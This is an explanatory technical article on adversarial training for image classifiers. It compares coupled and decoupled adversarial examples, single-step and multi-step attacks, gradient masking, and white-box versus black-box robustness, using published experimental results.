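# Coupled and decoupled adversarial examples in adversarial training: effects on white-box and black-box robustness

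## What coupled and decoupled adversarial examples are

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. For example, an attacker shifts every pixel of a correctly classified photograph by an amount too small for a person to notice, and the classifier then gives it a wrong label, often with high confidence. In adversarial training, the developer defends against this by computing such inputs during training and teaching the model to classify them correctly. The examples are coupled if the developer computes them by attacking the model being trained, and decoupled if the developer attacks a different model or different weights of the same model. This choice affects which attackers the trained model withstands.

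The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), limits how much the attacker can change the input. For images it usually caps the change to any single pixel, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified such a cap by the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should give the same answer when every pixel changes by less than that.

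### The training objective and the standard attacks

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input with correct label y, and δ for the perturbation. S is the set of permitted perturbations, L is the loss (a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse), and E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the permitted perturbation that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimisation is the training, which searches for weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. The same θ appears in both parts, so the objective as written requires coupled examples.

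For a deep network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, and attacks approximate it. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. FGSM keeps only the sign and moves every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction. It needs one gradient computation, which makes it a single-step attack. A close relative, Step-LL, moves the image towards the class that the model rates least likely. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the multi-step version:

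xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Each step has a smaller size α, and the projection Π brings any result that leaves the budget back inside it. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, using seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, from a random starting point. They also restarted PGD 100,000 times around single images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find perturbations with much higher loss than PGD does.

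Mądry and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for attacking the current weights. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, implies that if δ solves the inner problem for the current θ, then a small gradient step that lowers the loss at x + δ also lowers the worst-case loss. A perturbation computed on another model will not in general solve the inner problem for θ, so the guarantee does not apply. The theorem fits deep networks only loosely, because their loss functions are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds local maxima, so they also relied on the observation that the worst-case loss fell steadily during training.

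Whatever the method, robustness in this sense covers only the perturbations that S includes. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, tested Mądry's robust model for handwritten digits by rotating the digits 20 degrees and then running a multi-step attack within the usual perturbation budget. Accuracy dropped to 65%, although rotation alone caused an error rate below 5%.

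### Three attackers

The same paper by Tramèr and colleagues defines attackers by what they have access to. A white-box attacker has the training algorithm, the architecture, the training data, the random choices made in training and the final weights, so it can run FGSM or PGD directly on the deployed model, called the target model.

A transfer attacker knows the target model's architecture and training procedure, including any adversarial training, and can draw data from the same distribution, but does not know the model's weights or the random choices made in training it. The attacker therefore trains a surrogate model, uses white-box methods to generate adversarial examples against it, and submits them to the target, hoping they fool it too.

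A query attacker knows as much as a transfer attacker, but can also send inputs to the target model and use its outputs to choose the next input. If the outputs include class scores, the attacker can estimate the target's gradient by perturbing the input slightly and measuring how the scores change.

Transfer and query attacks are both black-box attacks, but only transfer attacks are decoupled by construction. A query attacker who estimates the target's gradient is optimising against the target itself, so the resulting examples are coupled to it even though the attacker never sees its weights. If the attacker instead uses the target's answers to train an imitation and attacks that, the examples are decoupled. A model that resists transfer attacks may therefore still fall to query attacks. White-box results don't reliably predict robustness to query attacks either. In *Adversarial training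 may be a double-edged sword*, Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021) found that adversarial training greatly improves white-box robustness but may bring a much smaller gain against decision-based attacks, which are query attacks that see only the predicted label. They attribute this to the way adversarial training reshapes the boundary between classes. A claim of "black-box robustness" is therefore of little use unless it specifies the kind of black-box attack.

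### The definition and its degrees

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average*, gave the two terms their exact meaning by splitting each round of adversarial training into an attack step and a weight-update step. The attack step is

x_adv = argmax over x′ in B(x) of L(mᵢ(θᵢ, x′), y)

and the weight-update step is

θ = θⱼ − η ∇_θ L(mⱼ(θⱼ, x_adv), y)

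where B(x) is the set of inputs within the budget around x, m is a model with weights θ, and η is the learning rate. If mᵢ and θᵢ in the attack step are the same as mⱼ and θⱼ in the update step, the example is coupled to the model mⱼ(θⱼ). Otherwise it is decoupled. Hwang and colleagues also write "optimized" for coupled and "suboptimal" for decoupled, because an example computed elsewhere is as a rule not the worst one that the budget allows against mⱼ. The vocabulary goes back to Tramèr and colleagues, who proposed to "decouple" the making of adversarial examples from the model in training by adding examples computed on fixed models that they had trained beforehand.

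Under a strict reading of the definition, an example is either coupled or decoupled, and a single weight update is enough to decouple it. But the model that generated the example can differ slightly or greatly from the model it is used on. Hwang and colleagues remark that in ordinary adversarial training a batch of examples is "slightly decoupled" from the model at every iteration but its own. Weights from much earlier in the same training run differ more, and *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) proposes using perturbations from such intermediate states. Another member of an ensemble (a group of networks that give a joint answer, for instance by averaging their outputs) differs more still, and an unrelated model with its own architecture and training data differs even more.

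Mądry and colleagues measured part of this range on their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which classified 87.3% of unperturbed test images correctly. Seven-step PGD on the network's own weights cut accuracy to 50.0%. Examples computed with the same attack on an independently initialised copy, trained in the same way, cut it to 64.2%. Examples computed on a copy trained without adversarial examples cut it only to 86.0%. Budget, attack and architecture were the same in each case, so the spread of 36 percentage points comes from the source weights alone.

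In a much larger comparison, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors of manipulated face images by combining six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. They attacked every detector with examples computed on every other, at a budget of 8/255, and counted how often a manipulated image that the target had caught now passed as authentic. Examples transferred more often when the source and target shared a network design, a broader architecture family, pretraining or training data. The factor that mattered most depended on the attack, so surrogates cannot all be ranked on a single scale of closeness. Under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, sharing the exact design added 22 percentage points to the success rate. Under an attack optimised to survive small rotations, shifts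 and noise, shared pretraining added 21 points and shared training data added 19.

When a defence is tested with transferred examples, averaging the results over sources can greatly understate what decoupled examples can do. In the same experiment, the average success rates were 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for the other attack. Mamede and colleagues then took, for each image, the strongest example from either attack across all sources except those with the target's design or its complete training data. The success rate rose to 64.5%. That figure is an upper bound, since a real attacker does not know in advance which source will work on which image.

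Whether an adversarial example is coupled depends on which model it is compared with. Hwang's definition compares the attacked model with the model that the developer updates, but an attacker later faces the model used at inference, which can be different. For example, Hwang and colleagues' own method averages the weights that the network passes through during the latest four epochs (passes through the training data) and uses the averaged weights at inference. Each example is coupled to the temporary weights that train on it, but the developer never attacks the final average. Because the average goes back into the network at the end of every epoch, the temporary and averaged weights stay close, and Hwang and colleagues regard the mismatch as no greater than in ordinary training. The mismatch can be considerable in an ensemble, where an example coupled to one member is decoupled from the whole.

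### A linear example

The effect of decoupling can be calculated by hand in a small model. Suppose a classifier scores an input by summing its four features with weights w = (3, −1, 2, 1) and adding a constant, and its answer is correct when the score is positive. A clean input scores 0.5. The attacker may change each feature by at most 0.1 and wants to bring the score below zero.

A white-box attacker lowers each feature that has a positive weight and raises each feature that has a negative weight, as FGSM does here. A transfer attacker does not know w, so it does the same using a surrogate with weights v = (2, 1, 1, −1).

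| Feature | Target weight | Coupled change | Effect on target score | Surrogate weight | Decoupled change | Effect on target score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 2 | −1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Total | | | −0.7 | | | −0.3 |

The coupled example lowers the target's score from 0.5 to −0.2, which causes an error, while the decoupled example lowers it only to 0.2, so the answer stays correct. The surrogate has the wrong sign on features 2 and 4, so the transfer attacker's changes to those features raise the target's score. The transfer attack would still succeed with a larger budget, but it needs a little over 0.167 per feature, compared with 0.071 for the coupled attack.

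In general the coupled attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁, which is 7 here. The decoupled attack lowers it by ε times w · sign(v), which is 3. Goodfellow and colleagues showed how the first quantity enters training. For an input whose correct answer is positive and whose clean score is s, training a logistic classifier on its own FGSM examples means minimising

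log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − s))

With examples from a fixed surrogate, the same derivation gives

log(1 + exp(ε w · sign(v) − s))

The second expression constrains w much less, because it penalises only w₁ + w₂ + w₃ − w₄, the sum of the weights multiplied by the surrogate's signs. Suppose that training moves the weights to (3, −3, 2, 2) and the constant adjusts to keep the clean score at 0.5. The penalised sum is now 3 − 3 + 2 − 2 = 0, so the surrogate's perturbation has no effect on the score, and the defence is perfect by the measure used in training. But the sum of the absolute weights has risen from 7 to 10, and a white-box attacker can push the score down to −0.5, further than before. Coupled training prevents this because the attack recomputes the signs after each change in the weights. The loss can then fall only if the absolute weights shrink or the clean score rises.

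Equivalently, ‖w‖₁ is the largest value of w · s over all sign patterns s. Four features have sixteen patterns, and one surrogate covers one of them. More surrogates with different patterns would narrow the gap, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and therefore 2³⁰⁷² patterns.

If no perturbation within the budget can make a model misclassify an input, then no transferred perturbation within that budget can either, so full white-box robustness implies black-box robustness. The reverse does not hold, because a model can resist transfer attacks from one or many surrogates and still be vulnerable to a white-box attack. Real networks, however, are fully robust on only some inputs, so a network with higher white-box accuracy than another may still do worse against a given transfer attack.

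White-box attacks do more damage in high dimensions. If the average absolute weight is m and there are n features, the coupled attack shifts the score by εmn, which grows with n even though no single feature changes by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% under FGSM with a budget of 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

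### Why decoupled examples work on deep networks

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, extended the comparison to models that are not linear. They treated the loss as approximately a straight line within the budget and, for simplicity, measured the size of a perturbation by its ordinary (Euclidean) length. With g for the target's gradient and ĝ for the surrogate's, the increase in the target's loss under a transfer attack is

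Δℓ = ε (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ ≤ ε‖g‖

The right-hand side is the increase under a white-box attack, which the transfer attack reaches when the surrogate equals the target. Dividing the left-hand side by the right gives the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so a transfer attack works better the more closely the gradients align. For the weights in the worked example, the cosine is about 0.59. When each feature is limited separately, as in the table, the corresponding ratio is 3/7, or 0.43.

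Transfer attacks often work, whereas they would rarely work if the gradients of different networks were unrelated and that cosine were near zero. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) describes transfer even between models that differ in both architecture and training data. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task end up with similar weights in effect, because each one approximates the same simple linear classifier. A perturbation then needs only a positive dot product with the target's gradient and a large enough budget to transfer. They tested this explanation by computing adversarial examples on a deep network and giving them to a shallow linear-type classifier. When both models erred, they agreed on the wrong class 84.6% of the time. The figure was only 54.3% for a markedly non-linear classifier, so the explanation covers much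 of the transfer they saw but not all of it.

Networks that differ only in their random seeds share nearly all their weaknesses unless they are adversarially trained. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve such networks for handwritten digits into an ensemble. Its error rate was 91.1% on examples optimised against the whole ensemble and 87.9% on examples optimised against one member. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 92.7% accuracy on clean images, 1.2% under PGD on its own weights, and 6.6% under PGD on a second network with a different random initialisation. When both networks were adversarially trained, the accuracies under attack were 47.1% and 57.7%. On larger images, decoupling weakens attacks more clearly, even without any defence. Tramèr and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with single-step examples at a budget of 16/256.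 Its error rate rose from 22.0% on clean images to 69.6% on its own examples, but only to 43.8% on examples from Inception v4.

Training on decoupled examples is worth trying because of these shared weaknesses. The sign patterns that surrogates produce are far from an arbitrary sample of the 2³⁰⁷² possible patterns, so a model that learns to resist examples from a few surrogates may also resist examples from surrogates not used in its training. A white-box attacker, however, is not limited to the shared patterns.

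The inequality of Demontis and colleagues holds only when the loss is nearly linear within the perturbation budget. Where the loss curves sharply around an input, the gradient at that input is a poor guide to the worst perturbation, so a single-step example computed on the target's own weights can do less damage than one computed on another model.

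## Training a model on its own adversarial examples, with one step or many

Training on single-step examples can produce such curvature. When a developer trains on FGSM or Step-LL examples computed on the current weights, those weights determine both how the model classifies an adversarial example and how harmful an example the attack finds. Training can therefore lower the loss either by classifying adversarial examples better or by changing the model so that the attack finds less harmful ones.

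### How a model can defeat a single-step attack without becoming robust

Tramèr and colleagues showed that, for a sufficiently flexible model, training on FGSM examples has at least two very different solutions. Training minimises L(h(x_FGSM), y), the loss of the model h on the FGSM example. In one solution,

L(h(x_FGSM), y) ≈ max L(h(x′), y) ≈ 0

where the maximum runs over all inputs x′ within the budget. No permitted perturbation causes a high loss, so the model is robust. In the other solution,

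L(h(x_FGSM), y) ≪ max L(h(x′), y)

Harmful perturbations still exist, but FGSM does not find them. Tramèr and colleagues call this a degenerate minimum. The training loss is low for both this model and a robust one, so minimizing it does not favour the robust model.

A one-pixel image shows how this can happen. Suppose the attacker may change the pixel by up to 0.1. The loss is 0.1 at the clean value and stays there as the pixel gets darker. As the pixel gets brighter, the loss dips slightly just above the clean value, then climbs to 3. The slope at the clean value is therefore negative, so FGSM darkens the pixel and ends at a loss of 0.1, although brightening it would have caused an error. This is an example of gradient masking, in which the gradient is accurate where FGSM computes it but misleading about the rest of the allowed range. It cannot happen with the linear classifier from earlier,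 because that classifier's loss rises in the same direction everywhere.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an Inception v3 classifier for ImageNet on its own Step-LL examples, with perturbation budgets up to 16/256. The model resisted single-step attacks but not multi-step ones. Because multi-step examples rarely transferred between models, Kurakin et al. concluded that the model should also be safe from black-box attackers.

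Tramèr and colleagues re-examined this model. They estimated the highest loss within the budget by running a multi-step attack on 1,000 test images, and measured how much of it Step-LL achieved. Step-LL reached 19% of the best loss found on an ordinary Inception v3 but 7% on the adversarially trained one, so the attack had become weaker relative to what was possible. The average cosine similarity between the single-step and multi-step perturbations also fell, from 0.13 to 0.02. The average gradient norm rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the attack weakened because the gradients pointed in the wrong direction, not because they had vanished.

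The error rates below are for the top-ranked label at a budget of 16/256. As a check, Tramèr and colleagues trained the second network, Inception ResNet v2, in the same way.

| Attack | Inception v3, ordinary | Inception v3, trained on Step-LL | Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | Inception ResNet v2, trained on Step-LL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% | 19.6% | 19.8% |
| Step-LL on Inception v4, transferred | 43.8% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
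| Step-LL on the model's own weights | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
| Random step, then Step-LL on own weights | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
| Two-step attack on own weights | 86.3% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |

The white-box Step-LL attack causes more errors than the transferred attack on both ordinary networks, as expected, but fewer on both adversarially trained networks. This reversal cannot reflect real white-box robustness, because an attacker who has the weights can always submit the transferred example instead. The white-box error of the adversarially trained Inception v3 is therefore at least 36.3%. The reversal is a useful test for gradient masking, because if an attack with less information succeeds more often, the attack with more information is failing for some reason other than robustness.

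The training lowered the error on black-box examples from Inception v4 by 7.5 percentage points, much less than the 43-point drop under the attack used in training.

The trained model had also done more than memorise the perturbations it saw. If it had only memorised them, its own Step-LL examples would have worked just as well on other networks as the ordinary model's did. But Inception v4 misclassified only 31.1% of the examples computed on the trained Inception v3, compared with 39.2% of those computed on the ordinary one.

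### A random first step

Since the misleading curvature lies close to the clean image, Tramèr and colleagues proposed moving away from the image before computing the gradient. Their attack, R+FGSM, or R+Step-LL in the version that targets the least likely class, has two parts:

x′ = x + α · sign(N(0, I))

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(x′))

The attack draws random noise from N(0, I) and keeps only the signs, so each pixel first moves up or down by α at random. The gradient step then uses the rest of the budget. In the one-pixel example, randomly brightening the pixel by 0.05 moves it out of the dip, and the gradient there points towards the high loss.

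With α at half the budget, this raised the error of the trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%. The two-step attack reached only 58.3% despite computing two gradients, so its first gradient was worse than a random direction. On the trained Inception ResNet v2, the two-step attack remained stronger, so masking was less severe.

The random step makes adversarial examples transfer less well, so an attacker who relies on transfer gains little from it. An attacker who can query the model could still use it by estimating the gradient at the shifted image.

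Tramèr and colleagues tried adding the random step to the training attack as a fix. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, the resulting model classified over 90% of R+FGSM examples correctly, but only 18.0% of 20-step PGD examples.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, had more success on CIFAR-10 by starting FGSM from a point drawn uniformly from the whole perturbation budget. Single-step training then came close to PGD training with a fraction of the computation. But it could fail abruptly. In this failure, which they named catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD falls to almost nothing within about an epoch, while accuracy under FGSM stays high. A developer who tests only with FGSM won't notice, so they measured PGD accuracy during training and stopped when it dropped.

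How well single-step training works depends on the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues found that with a large budget, FGSM-trained networks overfitted to the narrow set of examples FGSM produces. These networks did badly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD. With a small budget, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar examples, and FGSM is then a reasonable attack to train on.

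Tramèr and colleagues avoided the degenerate minimum by computing some examples on other, fixed models, whose gradients the training cannot alter. A developer can instead keep the examples coupled and use a stronger attack.

### What Danskin's theorem guarantees for coupled examples

PGD computes a new gradient after every small step, so a misleading gradient at the clean image affects only a small part of the path. This requires more computation than FGSM. Seven-step PGD needs seven gradients to make the example and one to update the weights, while FGSM needs two in total.

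Danskin's theorem explains why training on the result should work. Write φ(θ) for the robust loss at one input:

φ(θ) = max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Suppose that S is compact (closed and bounded), that L is continuous and has a gradient with respect to the weights that also varies continuously, and that exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum. Then

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

The worst perturbation δ* depends on the weights, but the formula can treat it as fixed. Because δ* already maximizes the loss, adjusting it slightly in response to a small change in the weights has no first-order effect on the loss. The developer can therefore run the attack, hold the resulting perturbation fixed, and take an ordinary gradient step on the perturbed example.

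For a decoupled perturbation δ′, the loss L(θ, x + δ′, y) is only a lower bound on φ(θ), so reducing it need not reduce φ(θ). In the linear example from the previous section, the target had weights (3, −1, 2, 1) and the surrogate had weights (2, 1, 1, −1). The target's robust loss depends on the sum of its absolute weights, which is 7. In a gradient step on the coupled example, the perturbation contributes −t · (1, −1, 1, 1) to the weights, where t is a small positive number, and the sum falls to 7 − 4t. With the decoupled example, it contributes −t · (1, 1, 1, −1). The weights become (3 − t, −1 − t, 2 − t, 1 + t), and their absolute values still add up to 7. The step makes the surrogate's perturbation less harmful but does not reduce the maximum effect a white-box attacker can have on the score.

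*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which a point that is not the true maximiser yields a gradient of zero, so training stops although the robust loss could still fall. The paper also uses a more general version of the theorem that covers losses that are not smooth, as in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for all negative inputs. This version still requires an exact maximiser, which PGD does not supply.

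### The objection of Latorre and colleagues

Even an exact solution of the inner maximisation problem may not give a direction that lowers the robust loss. Mądry and colleagues had concluded from Danskin's theorem that any such solution does, but *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which a step in that direction raises the robust loss at every learning rate.

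The difficulty arises when several perturbations tie for the maximum. Suppose two perturbations tie, and the gradients of their losses with respect to two weights are g₁ = (2, 1) and g₂ = (−1, 1). An attack finds the first perturbation, and the developer changes the weights by −ηg₁. To first order, the loss at the first perturbation changes by −5η, but the loss at the second changes by +η because g₁ · g₂ = −1. The robust loss is the larger of the two losses, so it increases.

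*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives a version of the theorem that covers ties. It assumes that the loss is convex in the weights, which is not true of deep networks. Instead of a single gradient, this version gives the set of all weighted averages of the gradients at the tied maximisers. In this example, the average with weights 1/3 and 2/3 is (0, 1), and a step of −η · (0, 1) lowers both losses by η.

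Latorre and colleagues proposed a method called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), DDi takes a finite set of adversarial examples for the same input and finds the best weighted combination of their gradients.

Near-ties are not rare in practice, though exact ties may be. The nearly equal maxima that Mądry and colleagues found by restarting PGD were far apart, at angles close to 90°. The evidence is mixed on whether the corresponding weight gradients conflict. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, Latorre and colleagues report that DDi gave better directions than PGD, and that on CIFAR-10 robustness rose faster early in training for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a step that rescales a layer's values within each batch). PGD training still performed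 better for networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, and they say that current theory cannot explain why. The objection therefore removes the general proof that coupled training descends, but PGD remains the practical choice.

### How exact the inner maximum has to be

If the theorem needs a maximiser and PGD only approaches one, it matters how close is close enough. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a measure. For a clean input x⁰ and a candidate example x̂,

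c(x̂) = ε‖∇ₓL‖₁ − (x̂ − x⁰) · ∇ₓL

with the gradient taken at x̂ on the current weights. The first term is the increase in loss that the full budget could buy if the gradient stayed constant, and the second is the part that the example already has. The measure is zero at a local maximum and grows as the example gets worse.

It also measures decoupling. In the linear example, if the loss is the negative of the score, c is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 for the coupled perturbation and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for the surrogate's.

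Wang and colleagues then proved a convergence result. If every training example has c at most δ (here a tolerance, not a perturbation), the average squared gradient of the robust loss over T updates is at most

4σ √(LΔ / T) + 2 L_θx² δ / μ

The first term shrinks as training goes on, but the second does not, so further training is not guaranteed to remove the error left by examples that stay far from the maximum. The constant μ comes from assuming that the loss is strongly concave in the input everywhere within the perturbation budget, which would mean it has a single peak. Mądry and colleagues' restarts found many peaks with lower loss between them, so the bound is better read as an explanation of how poor examples harm training than as a guarantee for real networks.

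When Wang and colleagues replaced PGD with plain FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs on CIFAR-10, the final model was more robust than one trained on PGD throughout, which the theory had not suggested. Strong examples were unnecessary and possibly harmful early in training, though they mattered later. The paper's method, dynamic training, starts with weak examples and strengthens them by lowering the permitted value of c towards zero.

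### White-box results of multi-step training

The table completes the coupled baseline with further attacks on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. It lists the network's accuracy under these attacks beside the seven-step PGD results, all at the same budget. CW is PGD with the loss function from an attack by Carlini and Wagner.

| Attack | On the network's own weights | On an adversarially trained copy | On an ordinarily trained copy |
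|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.1% | 67.0% | 85.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | 64.2% | 86.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | not reported | not reported |
| CW, 30 steps | 46.8% | 78.7% | not reported |

Every white-box attack does more damage to this network than its transferred counterpart, which was not true of the Step-LL models. More PGD steps also do more damage than fewer. However, the attacks rank differently when transferred. CW is nearly the strongest white-box attack but the weakest of the three transferred from the adversarially trained copy, so white-box strength is a poor guide to choosing a transfer attack.

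On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 on a 0–1 scale, the same method kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest white-box attack and at least 95.4% under every transferred attack. Tramèr and colleagues caution against generalising from this data set. Its images are nearly black and white, and rounding the pixels gives similar robustness without adversarial training.

Network size matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. When Mądry and colleagues trained small MNIST networks on PGD examples, the networks assigned every image to the same class, although they could learn the task from clean images. Larger networks reached a lower robust loss. Larger networks and stronger training attacks also made transferred examples less effective and reduced the correlation between source and target gradients. This is consistent with the cosine formula of Demontis and colleagues, in which transfer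 weakens as the gradients become less aligned.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now provides common ground for such comparisons by testing defences with AutoAttack. On ImageNet it uses a budget of 4/255. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, list the standings at the time of their study:

| Rank | Model | Training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swin-L, a large transformer | PGD-style training with heavy data augmentation, pretraining and weight averaging | 59.56% |
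| 2 | Swin-L combined with ConvNeXt V2 | Mixture of a robust and an ordinary model | 58.50% |
| 3 | ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network | As for rank 1 | 58.48% |
| 18 | ResNet-50 | Standard adversarial training | 34.96% |
| 21 | ResNet-18 | Standard adversarial training | 25.32% |

The best model still misclassified about two in five images under attack. These figures are not comparable with those for CIFAR-10, which has fewer classes and was attacked with a larger budget.

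### Does strong coupled training also stop black-box attackers?

Djilani and colleagues tested nine RobustBench models against fourteen black-box attacks at the same 4/255 budget, using 5,000 ImageNet images. Ten were transfer attacks, two (Square and SignFlip) used only the target model's outputs, and two combined queries with surrogate models. In a preliminary comparison of an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, most attacks fooled the ordinary network more than 40% of the time, but all of them fooled the adversarially trained network less than 17% of the time. Running the attacks longer made little difference.

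Models that withstood AutoAttack better also tended to withstand black-box attacks better:

| Attack (success rate) | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, white-box | 50.53% | 43.84% | 25.98% |
| MI-FGSM, transfer | 1.28% | 1.68% | 0.56% |
| LGV, transfer | 2.27% | 2.92% | 1.03% |
| SignFlip, query (labels only) | 4.60% | 4.29% | 1.65% |
| Square, query (class scores) | 20.58% | 16.05% | 8.65% |

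Robustness to AutoAttack only roughly tracks robustness to black-box attacks. ResNet-50 is clearly better than ResNet-18 under AutoAttack but slightly worse under both transfer attacks. Among the four strongest purely adversarially trained models, greater robustness to AutoAttack did not consistently improve robustness to black-box attacks. The second-ranked model, the mixture, did worse against several transfer attacks than networks with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that this is because its ordinary component resembles the surrogates that attackers usually use.

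The transfer rates were also very low partly because the surrogates had no adversarial training. When Djilani and colleagues switched to robust surrogates, the success rate of an attack called GHOST against Swin-L rose from 0.53% to 8.16%, and that of BASES, which adjusts a group of surrogates using the target's outputs, rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. The average gain across attacks and robust targets was 6.42 percentage points. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, the same switch lowered success rates by an average of 35 points. Gradient measurements on 1,000 images support the alignment explanation, since robust targets had gradients closer to those of robust surrogates, even across different architectures. Transfer tests with ordinary surrogates therefore overstate the robustness of models trained on coupled examples, as the gap between the last two columns of Mądry and colleagues' results already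 suggested. Even with robust surrogates, though, the 12.55% success rate of BASES was well below the white-box attack's 25.98%.

None of the nine models had learned mainly from decoupled examples, so *RobustBlack* shows that coupled training helps against black-box attackers but not whether it helps more than decoupled training. Wang and Yu (2019) made that comparison on a smaller scale in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/256, they compared ten-step PGD training with two other methods. The first trains on fixed examples computed beforehand on a single undefended network, a reduced form of the decoupled training that Tramèr and colleagues proposed. The second, their own, trains another network to generate perturbations while the classifier learns to resist them. The table gives accuracy. All attacks use PGD, and each surrogate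 is a copy trained from a different random seed.

| Training of the target | Clean | White-box | From undefended copy | From PGD-trained copy | From generator-trained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.59% | 1.32% | 22.88% | 75.06% | 55.34% |
| PGD (coupled) | 75.30% | 41.16% | 74.23% | 55.72% | 73.09% |
| Fixed examples (decoupled) | 87.17% | 11.35% | 85.19% | 67.41% | 70.98% |
| Generator | 91.08% | 44.28% | 79.48% | 74.04% | 66.74% |

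Decoupled training beat PGD training by 11 points against examples from an undefended network but lost by 30 points under the white-box attack. PGD training did worse on the transferred examples mainly because its accuracy on clean images was only 75.30%, 12 points below the decoupled model's. The transferred examples lowered its accuracy by only about one point more. Wang and Yu also explain the gap this way, saying that PGD examples are hard to learn alongside clean ones in a network of limited size. The transfer test was also easy for the decoupled model, because the attacker's surrogate was very similar to the network that had supplied its training examples.

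Wang and Yu write that PGD training is best under white-box PGD, but in their own CIFAR-10 results the generator-trained network is three points more accurate under that attack and far more accurate on clean images. No transferred attack lowers its accuracy more than the white-box attack does, so this test shows no sign of gradient masking. But ten PGD steps are a light attack, and the result would have to hold under a stronger one before it could count against PGD training.

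Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies comes from how they measure robustness. Djilani and colleagues count how often an attack changes the model's answer, while Wang and Yu count correct answers, so only Wang and Yu's measure penalizes a model for images it already gets wrong without an attack. In most of Wang and Yu's black-box tests, PGD training looks excellent by the first measure but mediocre by the second. The right measure depends on the use, and someone deploying a classifier cares about wrong answers whether or not an attacker caused them.

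If clean accuracy is the bottleneck, better coupled training should raise black-box accuracy without any decoupling, and results from Wang and colleagues support this. On CIFAR-10 with a small eight-layer network, standard PGD training gave 66.31% clean accuracy and 65.60% accuracy under transferred 20-step PGD, while dynamic training gave 72.17% and 72.02%. White-box accuracy under 20-step PGD also rose, from 40.02% to 42.40%. The surrogate was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which avoided the mismatch between ordinary surrogates and robust targets, although the difference in architecture may have weakened the attack.

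Rahmati and colleagues measured something else again. They fixed no budget, but looked for the smallest perturbation, by Euclidean length, that fools a network, and defined the robustness gain as

η = length needed on the adversarially trained network / length needed on the ordinary network

On ResNet-50 with ImageNet images, the white-box attack DeepFool needed perturbations with an average length of 0.209 to fool the ordinary network and 3.618 to fool the adversarially trained one, about 17 times as long. The ratio was smaller for decision-based attacks on 300 images, and smallest when the attacker had few queries.

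All the attacks still needed larger perturbations against the adversarially trained network, so adversarial training helped in every case. The gain is also smaller partly because an attacker with few queries finds a perturbation well above the minimum even on the ordinary network, which increases the denominator of η.

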